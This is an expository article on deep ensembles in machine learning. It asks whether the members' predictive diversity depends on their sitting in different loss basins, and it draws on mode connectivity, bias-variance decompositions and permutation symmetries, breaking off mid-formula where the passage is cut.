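# Does predictive diversity in deep ensembles require members to sit in different loss basins?

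## Deep ensembles, loss basins and the claim that links them

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks, called members, that share one design and are trained separately on the same task. The ensemble averages its members' predictions, and the average is usually more accurate than a typical member. Researchers commonly explain this by saying that separate training runs end in different basins, which are low-lying regions of a surface called the loss landscape. On this account, networks from different basins make different mistakes, which averaging partly cancels. The gain in accuracy and the different mistakes are easy to observe, but it is harder to determine whether the different basins have anything to do with them. The answer depends a good deal on how one defines a basin.

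### How a deep ensemble is trained and combined

The standard recipe for deep ensembles comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). A neural network for classification turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible class. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training by stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, using a batch of examples at a time, to lower the loss. The loss is a number that measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the correct labels.

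The recipe runs the whole procedure $M$ times, with $M = 5$ as the default. Each run has its own random starting weights and its own random order of examples, and every member trains on the complete dataset. Older ensemble methods forced members apart by giving each a bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the training data. Such a sample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their ensembles worse. Random starts and random ordering were enough. For a new input $x$, the ensemble's probability for class $y$ is the plain average

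$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_1(y \mid x) + p_2(y \mid x) + \dots + p_M(y \mid x)}{M},$$

where $p_m$ is the output of member $m$.

The ensemble gain is the accuracy of this average minus the average accuracy of the members. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) gives typical figures for five copies of ResNet20, a small image classifier. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the members averaged 93.0% and the ensemble reached 94.4%. The corresponding figures were 73.4% and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 55.4% and 62.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

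### Measuring predictive diversity

Averaging five identical networks gains nothing, so the members must differ in what they predict on the same inputs. That difference is predictive diversity. The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, which Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, define as the fraction of $N$ test inputs on which two networks choose different labels:

$$D(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_n;\theta_1) \neq f(x_n;\theta_2)\big].$$

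Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights, $f(x;\theta)$ is the label that the network with weights $\theta$ ranks highest, and the bracket equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 otherwise. Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more errors, and those errors can differ. Fort and colleagues therefore divide the disagreement rate by the error rate of the network they compare with a reference.

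Disagreement also ignores confidence. A finer measure is the variance of the probability that members give to the correct class $y$:

$$V(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(y \mid x) - \bar p(y \mid x)\big)^2,$$

averaged over the test set. The Jensen-Shannon divergence takes in all the classes at once:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\bar p(\cdot \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{c} p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

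It is zero when all members output the same probabilities and grows as they move away from their common average. (Fort and colleagues print the sum without the factor $1/M$, so absolute values may not be comparable between papers.)

An ensemble can be diverse on one measure and uniform on another. Suppose that two members face a two-class problem and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 to the correct class. They choose the same label, so their disagreement is zero, but the variance of their probabilities is 0.0225 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.06, using natural logarithms.

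These formulas measure diversity in the networks' outputs, and none of them depends on where the members' weights lie. A basin is a region of weight space, so the claim that diversity requires different basins links the members' outputs to the location of their weights.

### The loss landscape and its barriers

The loss landscape is the loss as a function $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ of all the weights. For a network with a million weights, it is a surface over a million-dimensional space, and training moves downhill on it. The traditional drawing shows separate valleys, each with a network at the bottom.

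To check whether high ground separates two trained networks, a researcher can walk in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and evaluate the loss on the way. Every point on the line is itself a network, whose weights are a weighted average of the two ends. The loss barrier is the highest rise on this walk. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis on combining networks by their weights, defines it for two networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of about equal loss as

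$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\lambda\in[0,1]} \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A + \lambda\theta_B\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

Two networks with a barrier close to zero are linearly connected, a property called linear mode connectivity. Independently trained networks normally are not. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) measured the test error on the line between pairs of them on CIFAR-10. For VGG-16, an older image classifier, the error reached 90% at the midpoint, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, a newer design with shortcuts between layers, the worst errors were 80% and 66%.

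An ensemble usually has more than two members, and checking every pair is not enough. Three networks can form a triangle whose edges all run over low ground while its middle rises into a hill. Joint connectivity rules this out by requiring that any weighted average of all the members' weights perform about as well as the members do. Lion and colleagues measure it in accuracy:

$$q_{\text{joint}}(\lambda) = \mathrm{Acc}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i\theta_i\Big) - \sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i\,\mathrm{Acc}(\theta_i),$$

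where the $\lambda_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. They draw the $\lambda_i$ at random, uniformly over all such mixtures, and average the result over many draws. A value near zero means that the members are jointly connected. For their ordinary deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 the value was −71.7 percentage points: the members score 93%, and a network built from a random mixture of their weights scores about 21%. Averaging predictions helps these networks, and averaging their weights ruins them.

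### Curved paths between separate networks

Two trained networks with a high loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be joined by a curved path of low loss. Two groups independently found such paths in 2018. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) used a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks on the line between two trained ones, moved each intermediate network at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and added more networks wherever the loss along the chain was still high. They did this for ten independently trained networks of each architecture. For the deeper networks, test error at the worst point of the path was only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points higher than at the ends on CIFAR-10, and 0.8 to 2.2 points higher on CIFAR-100. For small, shallow networks the increase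 was somewhat larger, up to 3.3 points. These figures are upper bounds, since a better search might find a lower path. Draxler and colleagues concluded that the minima are best seen as points on "a single connected manifold of low loss".

Garipov and colleagues found that a low-loss path between two trained networks can be very simple. They fixed the networks as endpoints, joined them with two straight segments that met at a movable bend, and trained the bend's position to lower the average loss at random points along the segments. One bend was enough to keep training loss and test error nearly constant along the whole path, in architectures where the straight line between the endpoints passed through networks that performed very poorly.

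The networks at the two ends of such a path make different predictions. Draxler and colleagues report that, for their residual and densely connected networks, the sets of test images misclassified at any two minima overlapped by at most 70%. Fort and colleagues built their own low-loss path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions diverged from those of the starting network.

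If a basin is any region that one can cross without the loss rising, nearly all the solutions that training finds seem to share a single basin. Their predictions still differ, so under this definition diversity does not require different basins. The evidence for one connected region comes from a modest number of networks on two image datasets, but these are the kind of networks that deep ensembles are made of.

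### Rival meanings of "basin" and "mode"

People who hold the belief do not use "basin" in this sense, and the literature has several others. Lion and colleagues define a basin as the approximately convex region of low loss around a minimum. In their July 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg write of basins of attraction. A basin of attraction usually means all the starting points from which descent leads to the same minimum. This definition fits neural networks badly because the random order of the training examples also affects where a run ends, so one starting point can lead to different endpoints.

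"Mode" is even more ambiguous. For Garipov and colleagues, and for Lion and colleagues, a mode is a minimum in weight space. Fort and colleagues state in a footnote that they use the word for "unique functions", so two different sets of weights that compute the same outputs count as one mode. Under that definition, it is nearly true by definition that networks from different modes are diverse, because different functions must differ on some input. Fort and colleagues measured how much they differ, but their result concerns functions and does not by itself show whether barriers separate the networks in weight space. Later writers often conflate the two meanings. Gillis and Trappenberg, for example, explain the work of Fort and colleagues in terms of "distinct modes (basins) separated by high-loss barriers".

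As a working definition, a basin is a low-loss region whose networks are linearly connected to one another. Anyone with two trained networks can test this by evaluating the loss at a few dozen points on the line between them. The definition is also close to the convex region of Lion and colleagues, since a convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Most importantly, it allows the claim to turn out true or false. The claim would already be refuted if any curved path counted as a connection, and it would be true by definition if a basin meant a distinct function.

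This definition requires a threshold for "close to zero", and a barrier in training loss need not match one in test loss. Linear connectivity also does not divide networks into separate groups. In the one-bend path, the network at the bend is linearly connected to both ends, because the loss is low along each segment, but the ends are not linearly connected to each other. Basins in this sense can overlap, so there may be no single answer to how many basins an ensemble covers. One can still ask whether a given set of members is connected pair by pair and whether it is connected jointly.

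### The common belief and the methods built on it

Lion and colleagues set out to test the belief that "diversity is achieved by visiting different basins in the loss landscape." There are good reasons for this belief. Independently trained networks are separated by high loss barriers and make usefully different errors. Fort and colleagues found that methods that use less compute by drawing several networks from the neighbourhood of a single trained one tend to yield more similar predictions. The mechanism is also plausible, since networks close together in the same basin have probably learned much the same internal features, whereas a new random start can lead to different ones.

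The belief still appears in surveys. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the success of deep ensembles to members reaching different basins, and they hold that the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from methods that cover several modes. In their comparison table, they rate snapshot ensembles, which collect their members from one training run, below deep ensembles and note that snapshot ensembles explore a "single basin". They mark this rating as inferred from the method's structure, with limited direct testing, so the belief is used as evidence for the rating as well as an explanation of it.

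Snapshot ensembles themselves began as an attempt to act on the belief. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, wanted several networks for the price of one training run. Their tool was the learning rate, the size of the steps that training takes. They split a run of $T$ steps into $M$ cycles and set the learning rate at step $t$ to

$$\alpha(t) = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(t-1,\lceil T/M\rceil)}{\lceil T/M\rceil}\right)+1\right).$$

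The rate begins each cycle at $\alpha_0$, falls almost to zero so that the network settles into a minimum, and then jumps back up. Huang and colleagues intend the jump to move the network out of one minimum so that it can find another. They save the weights just before each jump and average the predictions of the saved networks. With six cycles of 50 epochs (passes through the data), this method gave an error of 17.4% on CIFAR-100 for a large DenseNet, an image classifier, compared with 19.3% for a single network with the same total training.

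They also tried starting each cycle from fresh random weights, which should work better if diversity requires different basins. The error was 18.4%, worse than without the fresh starts. But each fresh network had only a sixth of the usual training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of shorter training. On some smaller networks, whether fresh starts lowered the error depended on $\alpha_0$. Researchers also disagree about whether the jumps move a network into a new basin. Lion and colleagues class snapshot ensembles with the methods that escape basins, while Gillis and Trappenberg think the snapshots typically stay in one.

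Lion and colleagues put fast geometric ensembling, the method of Garipov and colleagues, in the same class, but the label fits poorly. Garipov and colleagues reasoned from their curved paths that if low-loss routes lead away from every trained network, there should be no need to cross high-loss regions. They designed the method to find diverse networks "without leaving a region that corresponds to low test error". It trains one network for about 80% of the usual time, then runs learning-rate cycles of 2 to 4 epochs and saves a network when the rate is lowest in each cycle. On CIFAR-100, with a 164-layer residual network, successive saved networks lay about 7 units apart in weight space, against about 40 for snapshot ensembles. Using the compute of one training run, the method reached an error of 20.2%, compared with 20.9% for snapshots and 21.5% for a single ordinary network.

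The members were less diverse than independently trained networks. Two networks from the same run disagreed on 14.6% of the test images, while two independently trained networks disagreed on 20.0%. Networks from the same run therefore disagreed nearly three quarters as often, even though they began the last fifth of training at the same point.

### Three readings of the claim

"Diversity comes from different basins" can mean that different basins are necessary for diversity, that they are sufficient for it, or only that ordinary training happens to produce it that way. Papers switch between these meanings and often cite evidence for one as support for another.

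The strongest claim is that diversity requires different basins, and this is the claim that matters to anyone designing ensembles that take less compute to train. The serious version is that linearly connected networks cannot be as diverse as independent ones while remaining as accurate. Hardly anyone would defend the absolute version, that there is no diversity at all inside a basin. A single good counterexample would refute the serious version, and Garipov and colleagues may have come close to one. They combined the network at one end of a low-loss curve with a second network partway along it. On CIFAR-100, this pair began to beat a single network when the second was about a tenth of the way along the curve, and from four tenths onward it did as well as a pair of independently trained networks. If the curve is a path with one bend, its first half is a straight segment of low loss, so a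 network four tenths of the way along is linearly connected to the starting end and in the same basin by the definition used here. However, finding the path required a second, independently trained network as its other endpoint. Such a result would therefore show that useful diversity exists within a basin, but would leave open whether anyone could find it without first training a network outside that basin.

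The claim that different basins are sufficient for predictive diversity is easier to challenge than the claim that they are necessary. Reordering a network's hidden neurons leaves its outputs unchanged but can put a loss barrier between the original and the reordered copy. Barriers between independently trained networks could still reliably accompany diversity, but that would be a claim about training rather than about loss landscapes.

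The third reading is the most modest. Training from a new random start produces a network that predicts differently and is separated from the first by a loss barrier. Both could result from the independence of the runs, without the barrier contributing to the difference in predictions. Comparing ordinary deep ensembles with ordinary single networks cannot test this, because the barrier and the difference in predictions always occur together. Testing it requires experiments that vary one without the other, either by making networks in the same basin predict differently or by moving networks between basins while keeping their predictions the same.

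## What the bias-variance account requires of ensemble members

The standard explanation of why averaging helps is older than deep ensembles and does not involve loss landscapes. It rests on exact identities that relate the error of an average to the errors of the members. These identities specify how much the members' predictions have to differ, and they reduce the claim about basins to a question about a single number, which experiments can at least try to measure.

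### The ambiguity decomposition

The simplest case is a network that predicts a number and incurs the squared error as its loss. Suppose $M$ members predict $f_1,\dots,f_M$ for an input whose true value is $y$, and let $\bar f$ be their average. Each member's error splits into two parts:

$$f_m - y = (f_m - \bar f) + (\bar f - y).$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives

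$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The ensemble's error equals the members' mean error minus the spread of their predictions around the average prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, named this spread the ambiguity. It does not depend on the target $y$, so one can estimate it on unlabelled data.

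If three ensemble members predict 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for a target of 1, their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0, with a mean of 0.0667. The average prediction is 0.8, and the variance around it is 0.0267. Subtracting this variance from the mean squared error gives 0.04, the squared error of the average prediction.

Spread helps only if the members stay accurate. If the predictions change to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, the ambiguity quadruples to 0.1067, but the members' mean error rises to 0.1467, so the ensemble's error is still 0.04. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, saw the same trade-off in ensembles that classified handwritten digits. Networks with 20 hidden neurons formed a more diverse ensemble than networks with 100, but the larger networks individually performed so much better that their ensemble did too.

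Like the measures of predictive diversity, this decomposition has no term for the location of the weights. Three members that predict 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 produce an ensemble error of 0.04 whether their weights lie in one basin or in three. Some later formulas sort training runs by basin, but they still measure how much the predictions vary. Basins can therefore affect an ensemble only through its members' predictions.

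### Correlation between members

The decomposition describes an ensemble that already exists. To predict how well a newly trained ensemble will do, we treat its prediction $f$ at a fixed input as random, because training involves random choices. Ignoring label noise, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. The bias is the difference between the average prediction over all possible training runs and the truth. Adding members from the same training procedure can reduce the variance but doesn't change the bias.

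Suppose each member has variance $s^2$ and any two members have correlation $r$. The variance of the average is the sum of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances, divided by $M^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar f) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2}{M^2} = r s^2 + \frac{(1-r)s^2}{M}.$$

With five members and $r = 0.1$, the variance falls to $0.28s^2$. With $r = 0.8$, it falls only to $0.84s^2$, and even infinitely many members would leave $0.8s^2$. The expected ambiguity equals this reduction in variance, $(1-1/M)(1-r)s^2$, so for fixed $M$ and $s^2$, lower correlation means higher predictive diversity.

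A large ensemble averages away uncorrelated variance, so accepting noisier members in return for lower bias can improve its predictions. In *Learning with ensembles*, Sollich and Krogh solved a simple model of linear learners exactly and found that large ensembles do best when their members overfit the training data. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) concluded in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* that the best settings for one network need not be the best for an ensemble. However, directly rewarding spread in members' predictions during training can make an ensemble worse.

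The correlation has to come from something the members share. If only the random choices made in training count as random, two networks trained separately on a fixed dataset are independent draws from the same distribution, so $r$ is zero. If the dataset also counts as random, the members share it and $r$ rises above zero. Members confined to one basin also share that basin, which is another possible source of correlation.

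### Variance between basins and within them

Let $B$ be the basin in which a run ends. The law of total variance splits the run-to-run variance of a prediction into two parts:

$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid B)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]$ is the average prediction of all runs that end in basin $B$. The between-basin variance, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B])$, measures how much these averages differ between basins. The within-basin variance, $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid B)]$, measures how much predictions differ among runs that end in the same basin.

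Now build two ensembles. One takes $M$ independent members from a single basin, itself picked at random. The other takes each member from an independently picked basin. Their variances are

$$\text{one basin:}\quad \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid B)]}{M}, \qquad \text{independent basins:}\quad \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f\mid B)]}{M}.$$

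Let $\beta$ be the between-basin variance as a share of $s^2$. It is also the correlation between two members of the one-basin ensemble, so the earlier numbers apply here. Averaging five members from independent basins reduces the variance to $0.2s^2$, whatever the value of $\beta$. Averaging five from a single basin reduces it to $0.28s^2$ if $\beta = 0.1$, but only to $0.84s^2$ if $\beta = 0.8$. For any ensemble size, the expected reduction in error from a single basin is $1-\beta$ times the reduction from independent basins.

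The claim that diversity requires different basins therefore means that $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance that lies between basins, is close to 1. If $\beta$ is close to 0, placing members in different basins gains almost nothing. The algebra allows either value, so $\beta$ has to be measured.

Gupta, Smith and colleagues (2022) prove in *Ensembling over Classifiers* that holding a source of randomness fixed moves the variance it explains into the estimated bias. In their example, the fixed source is the training set, because a researcher usually has only one. If the basin is fixed instead, between-basin variance appears as bias, an error that all members share and that adding members from that basin will not remove.

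### Shared basin and shared history

It is difficult to measure $\beta$ by training many networks and sorting them by basin. Independently trained networks are hardly ever linearly connected, so almost every group would contain only one network. Researchers therefore have to produce networks in the same basin deliberately, most often by branching several runs from one partly trained network. A single label $B$ is also an idealisation, because basins defined by linear connection can overlap.

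Such an experiment conditions on a shared training history $H$, which is not the same as a shared basin. The branches inherit what their common ancestor had learned, so they would resemble one another even if the loss landscape had no barriers.

In one case, at least, the direction of the error is known. If the branches separate late enough for the history to determine the basin, then knowing $H$ means knowing $B$ and more besides, and

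$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid H]\big) \;\geq\; \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid B]\big).$$

The basin can then explain no more of the variance than the shared history does. If branches differ nearly as much as independent networks do, $\beta$ must be small. If they differ much less, either the basin or the inheritance could be responsible, and the experiment cannot separate the two. Shared-start experiments can therefore refute the claim about basins much more easily than they can confirm it.

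In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Garipov and colleagues, networks saved from one run disagreed 73% as often as independent ones. If disagreement behaved like variance, the shared history would explain about 27% of the variance, and the basin no more than that. This estimate is rough, because disagreement is not variance and the saved networks followed one another in a single run instead of branching independently.

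### Sources of run-to-run variance

Random initial weights are one of several reasons why two runs differ, and averaging does not remove them all. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance between the initial parameters $P$ and the training data $D$:

$$s^2 = V_P + V_D + V_{PD}.$$

The parameters alone explain $V_P$, the data alone explain $V_D$, and $V_{PD}$ is the interaction, which only the two together explain. An ensemble of $M$ networks with different initial parameters and one training set has variance

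$$\frac{V_P}{M} + V_D + \frac{V_{PD}}{M}.$$

Averaging over initializations thus removes the variance they cause, leaving only the variance due to the choice of training set. Adlam and Pennington calculated each term exactly for a simplified network with a random, fixed first layer. When the network is just large enough to fit its training data, $V_{PD}$ grows without limit while the other terms stay finite. Averaging over either initializations or datasets therefore removes the peak in test error at that size.

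Adlam and Pennington also show that "variance due to initialisation" can be ambiguous. To apply the law of total variance, one must choose a source to condition on, and the interaction then counts towards the other source. Earlier researchers conditioned on the data and so attributed the peak to optimisation, but they would have attributed it to the data if they had conditioned on the parameters. The basin split has a similar bias, since any effect that depends jointly on the basin and on other random choices counts as within-basin variance.

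Interactions are large in practice. *The FID Lottery* (2026) repeatedly trained SiT, an image generator, varying the initial weights, the data order and the random noise used in the training loss, either together or one at a time. It compared the runs by FID, which measures how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones (lower is better). When all three sources varied, the standard deviation of FID between runs was 0.438. Varying only the noise gave 77% of that, only the initial weights 67%, and only the data order 51%. Squaring these percentages gives shares of the variance, which add up to about 129%. The total exceeds 100% because each single-source experiment includes that source's interactions with the others, so interactions are counted more than once.

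*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, about $6\cdot10^{-11}$, produced nearly as much variability as all the other sources combined. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, replicated the effect but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Training can therefore produce different networks without a new set of random weights. But a tiny change at the start could also send a run to a different basin, so these results don't settle whether diversity requires different basins.

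The spread of overall scores is also a poor guide to predictive diversity. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same settings and different random seeds. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.15 percentage points. Yet only 36.2% of them classified test image 776 correctly, and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. Runs with almost equal overall accuracy can therefore disagree often on particular images. The variance in the formulas above measures this variation between runs at a given input.

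### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which is $-\ln p(y\mid x)$, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The logarithm is curved in such a way that averaging probabilities can never give a higher loss than the members' mean loss. But the size of the improvement now depends on the correct answer. Wood and colleagues show that for a class $y$ it equals

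$$\ln\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y\mid x)}{\big(\prod_m p_m(y\mid x)\big)^{1/M}},$$

the logarithm of the arithmetic mean of the members' probabilities divided by their geometric mean.

Suppose two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and the second 0.1 and 0.4. If the first class is correct, the members' mean loss is 0.308 and the ensemble's is 0.288, an improvement of 0.020. If the second class is correct, the mean loss is 1.609 and the ensemble's is 1.386, an improvement of 0.223. The same disagreement therefore reduces the loss about eleven times as much when both members favour the wrong class.

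Combining the members instead by taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each class, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, removes this dependence on the label. The improvement is then the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the members, which is 0.067 in the example whichever class is correct.

Deep ensembles nearly always use the arithmetic mean of their members' probabilities. Using a definition of variance suited to cross-entropy, Gupta and colleagues prove that this averaging cannot increase the variance but can raise or lower the bias, depending on the label. Geometric averaging leaves the bias unchanged. In their experiments with large residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both methods reduced the variance by similar amounts. Arithmetic averaging also reduced the bias and so reached a lower loss, though most of its improvement still came from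 the reduction in variance.

*Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (Adlam, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) derives a law of total variance for a family of losses that includes both squared error and cross-entropy, so the variance can still be divided into between-basin and within-basin parts. However, the factor of $1/M$ no longer holds exactly, so $1-\beta$ only approximates the share of the gain that an ensemble keeps when all its members are in one basin.

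### Accuracy and the disagreement-error ratio

Accuracy is harder still, because each answer is either right or wrong. Wood and colleagues prove that, whatever rule is used to combine members, the gain in accuracy depends on the labels as well as on the members' predictions.

Jordan's two images show why. Suppose five networks vote, and the vote succeeds only if at least three of them are right. On image 796, where each network is right with probability 0.607, the vote succeeds about 69% of the time. On image 776, where the probability is 0.362, it succeeds about 25% of the time. Voting helps on one image and hurts on the other, although the networks are in two minds about both. (With ten classes a vote can also succeed without a strict majority, which softens the harm.)

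Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, nevertheless found useful limits on the gain. They measured the gain by the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), the fraction of the members' average error that a majority vote removes. Lion and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of voting, but the same calculation can be applied to their results. Averaging removed 20% of the errors on CIFAR-10, 18% on CIFAR-100 and 17% on Tiny ImageNet. These relative gains are almost equal, although the gain in percentage points was more than five times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

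The predictor of this gain is the disagreement-error ratio (DER), the average disagreement rate between two members divided by their average error rate. For a problem with $K$ classes, Theisen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{DER} \;\geq\; \mathrm{EIR} \;\geq\; \frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\mathrm{DER} - \frac{3K-4}{K}.$$

The proof assumes a condition called competence. For every $t$ between 0 and ½, inputs on which the share of wrong members lies between $t$ and ½ must be at least as common as inputs on which it lies between ½ and $1-t$. Loosely, images like 796, which most members classify correctly, must be at least as common as images like 776, which most members misclassify. The condition held in the ensembles tested.

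With two classes, members that err on 20% of inputs and disagree on 30% have a disagreement-to-error ratio of 1.5, so the vote removes at least half of their errors. If they disagree on only 10%, the ratio is 0.5 and the vote removes at most half. The lower limit is much weaker with ten classes, where it guarantees no improvement unless the ratio exceeds about 1.44. In experiments, the ratio and the improvement were more closely related than the theorem implies, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings, although the slope varied with the type of model.

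The ratio depended heavily on whether the members fitted their training data perfectly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of network width and batch size. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of networks with zero training error, and these ensembles improved much less than the others. The ratio was also below 1 on all seven language tasks they tried with BERT, a language model. They used 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained from different random weights and then trained further on each task's small dataset. Random forests, which average decision trees, gained much more.

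The neural networks in these comparisons had independent random starts, which normally lead to separate basins. Some of the ensembles still had ratios above 1, while others had ratios well below it, so independent starts are evidently not enough for a large gain. These experiments do not test whether networks in a single basin could do as well.

### Lower loss without better output

Each of these identities applies to a particular loss, which may not be what a user cares about. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, tested ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step a network estimates the score, the direction to change the noisy image to make it more probable. The training loss is a squared error in this estimate, so the ambiguity decomposition applies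 directly.

Averaging the scores of five networks on CIFAR-10 lowered the training loss from 0.0284 to 0.0280, but FID rose from 4.79 to 4.98, meaning the images got slightly worse. On FFHQ, a dataset of face photographs, averaging four networks improved FID from 24.20 to 23.44, but the best single network had an FID of 21.7. A small improvement in the estimate at each step does not necessarily improve the final images.

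The drop in loss was tiny partly because the networks were so similar. Razafindralambo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that diffusion models with different initial weights tend to converge to similar functions, so separate random starts may add little diversity here. Larger initial weights in the final layer made the networks' outputs more varied, but the average still scored worse than its members, 5.21 against 5.07. The researchers also tried to increase diversity by training each network without two of the ten classes. Averaging then improved FID from 9.65 to 7.13, but that was still far worse than an ordinary network trained on all the data.

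On the face photographs, the best method picked one of the four networks at random for each image and used it throughout, instead of averaging the networks' scores. This lowered FID to 20.36, better than any single network. Razafindralambo and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks capture useful variety in the images, and that averaging blurs it.

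## Mathematical cases that separate diversity from basins

The algebra of variance does not constrain $\beta$, the share of run-to-run variance that lies between basins. Both extremes occur in networks small enough to check by hand, where some pairs sit in different basins and make identical predictions, while others share a basin and make very different ones. It is harder to say whether the large networks in a deep ensemble resemble either case, and much of the evidence comes from research on the symmetries of neural networks.

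### Barriers between identical networks

A hidden neuron has no fixed place in its layer. Swap two neurons, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, and the next layer receives the same sums as before. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, write this for a whole layer. Let $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ be the weights and biases of layer $\ell$, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. The new weights

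$$W_\ell' = P W_\ell, \qquad b_\ell' = P b_\ell, \qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

compute the same function as the old ones. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it, and $P^\top P$ is the identity, so the next layer undoes the reordering.

Two neurons are enough to produce a barrier. Take the network

$$f(x) = \max(0, u_1 x) + \max(0, u_2 x)$$

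with $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$. It computes $|x|$, so it fits the training points $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ perfectly if both have the target 1. Swapping the neurons gives $u_1 = -1$ and $u_2 = 1$, which also computes $|x|$. Halfway between the two networks, both weights are zero and the output is zero everywhere. The mean squared error is 0 at each end and 1 in the middle. The two networks are in different basins, but their predictions never differ.

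The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) used randomly permuted copies of one trained network as stand-ins for independently trained ones. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers between copies resembled the barriers between independent runs. An "ensemble" of five permuted copies of a single network would therefore have members about as far apart, with barriers about as high, as those of a real deep ensemble, yet averaging their predictions would gain nothing.

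Training can reach these copies. The usual random starts make every ordering of the neurons equally likely, so a permuted set of starting weights is exactly as probable as the original. If training then uses the same examples in the same order, it ends at the permuted copy of the original result. Two random starts will practically never be permuted copies of each other, so different basins and different predictions normally occur together. But two networks can have a full-height barrier between them and still make identical predictions.

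Ensemble members can sit in different basins and still make identical predictions, even if basins are defined more loosely to allow curved paths. Consider $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$ with one training point, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give $f(x) = x$, but any path between them must pass through $w_1 = 0$, where the output is zero and the squared error is 1. Larger linear networks, which have no activation function between their layers, can also have a disconnected set of minima. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in such networks with invertible weight matrices, suitable permutations bring any two minima into the same connected piece, provided that each hidden layer has at least two neurons. The path inside that piece may still be curved.

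### Different predictions in one straight valley

The opposite case needs only two weights and no hidden neurons. Let

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2,$$

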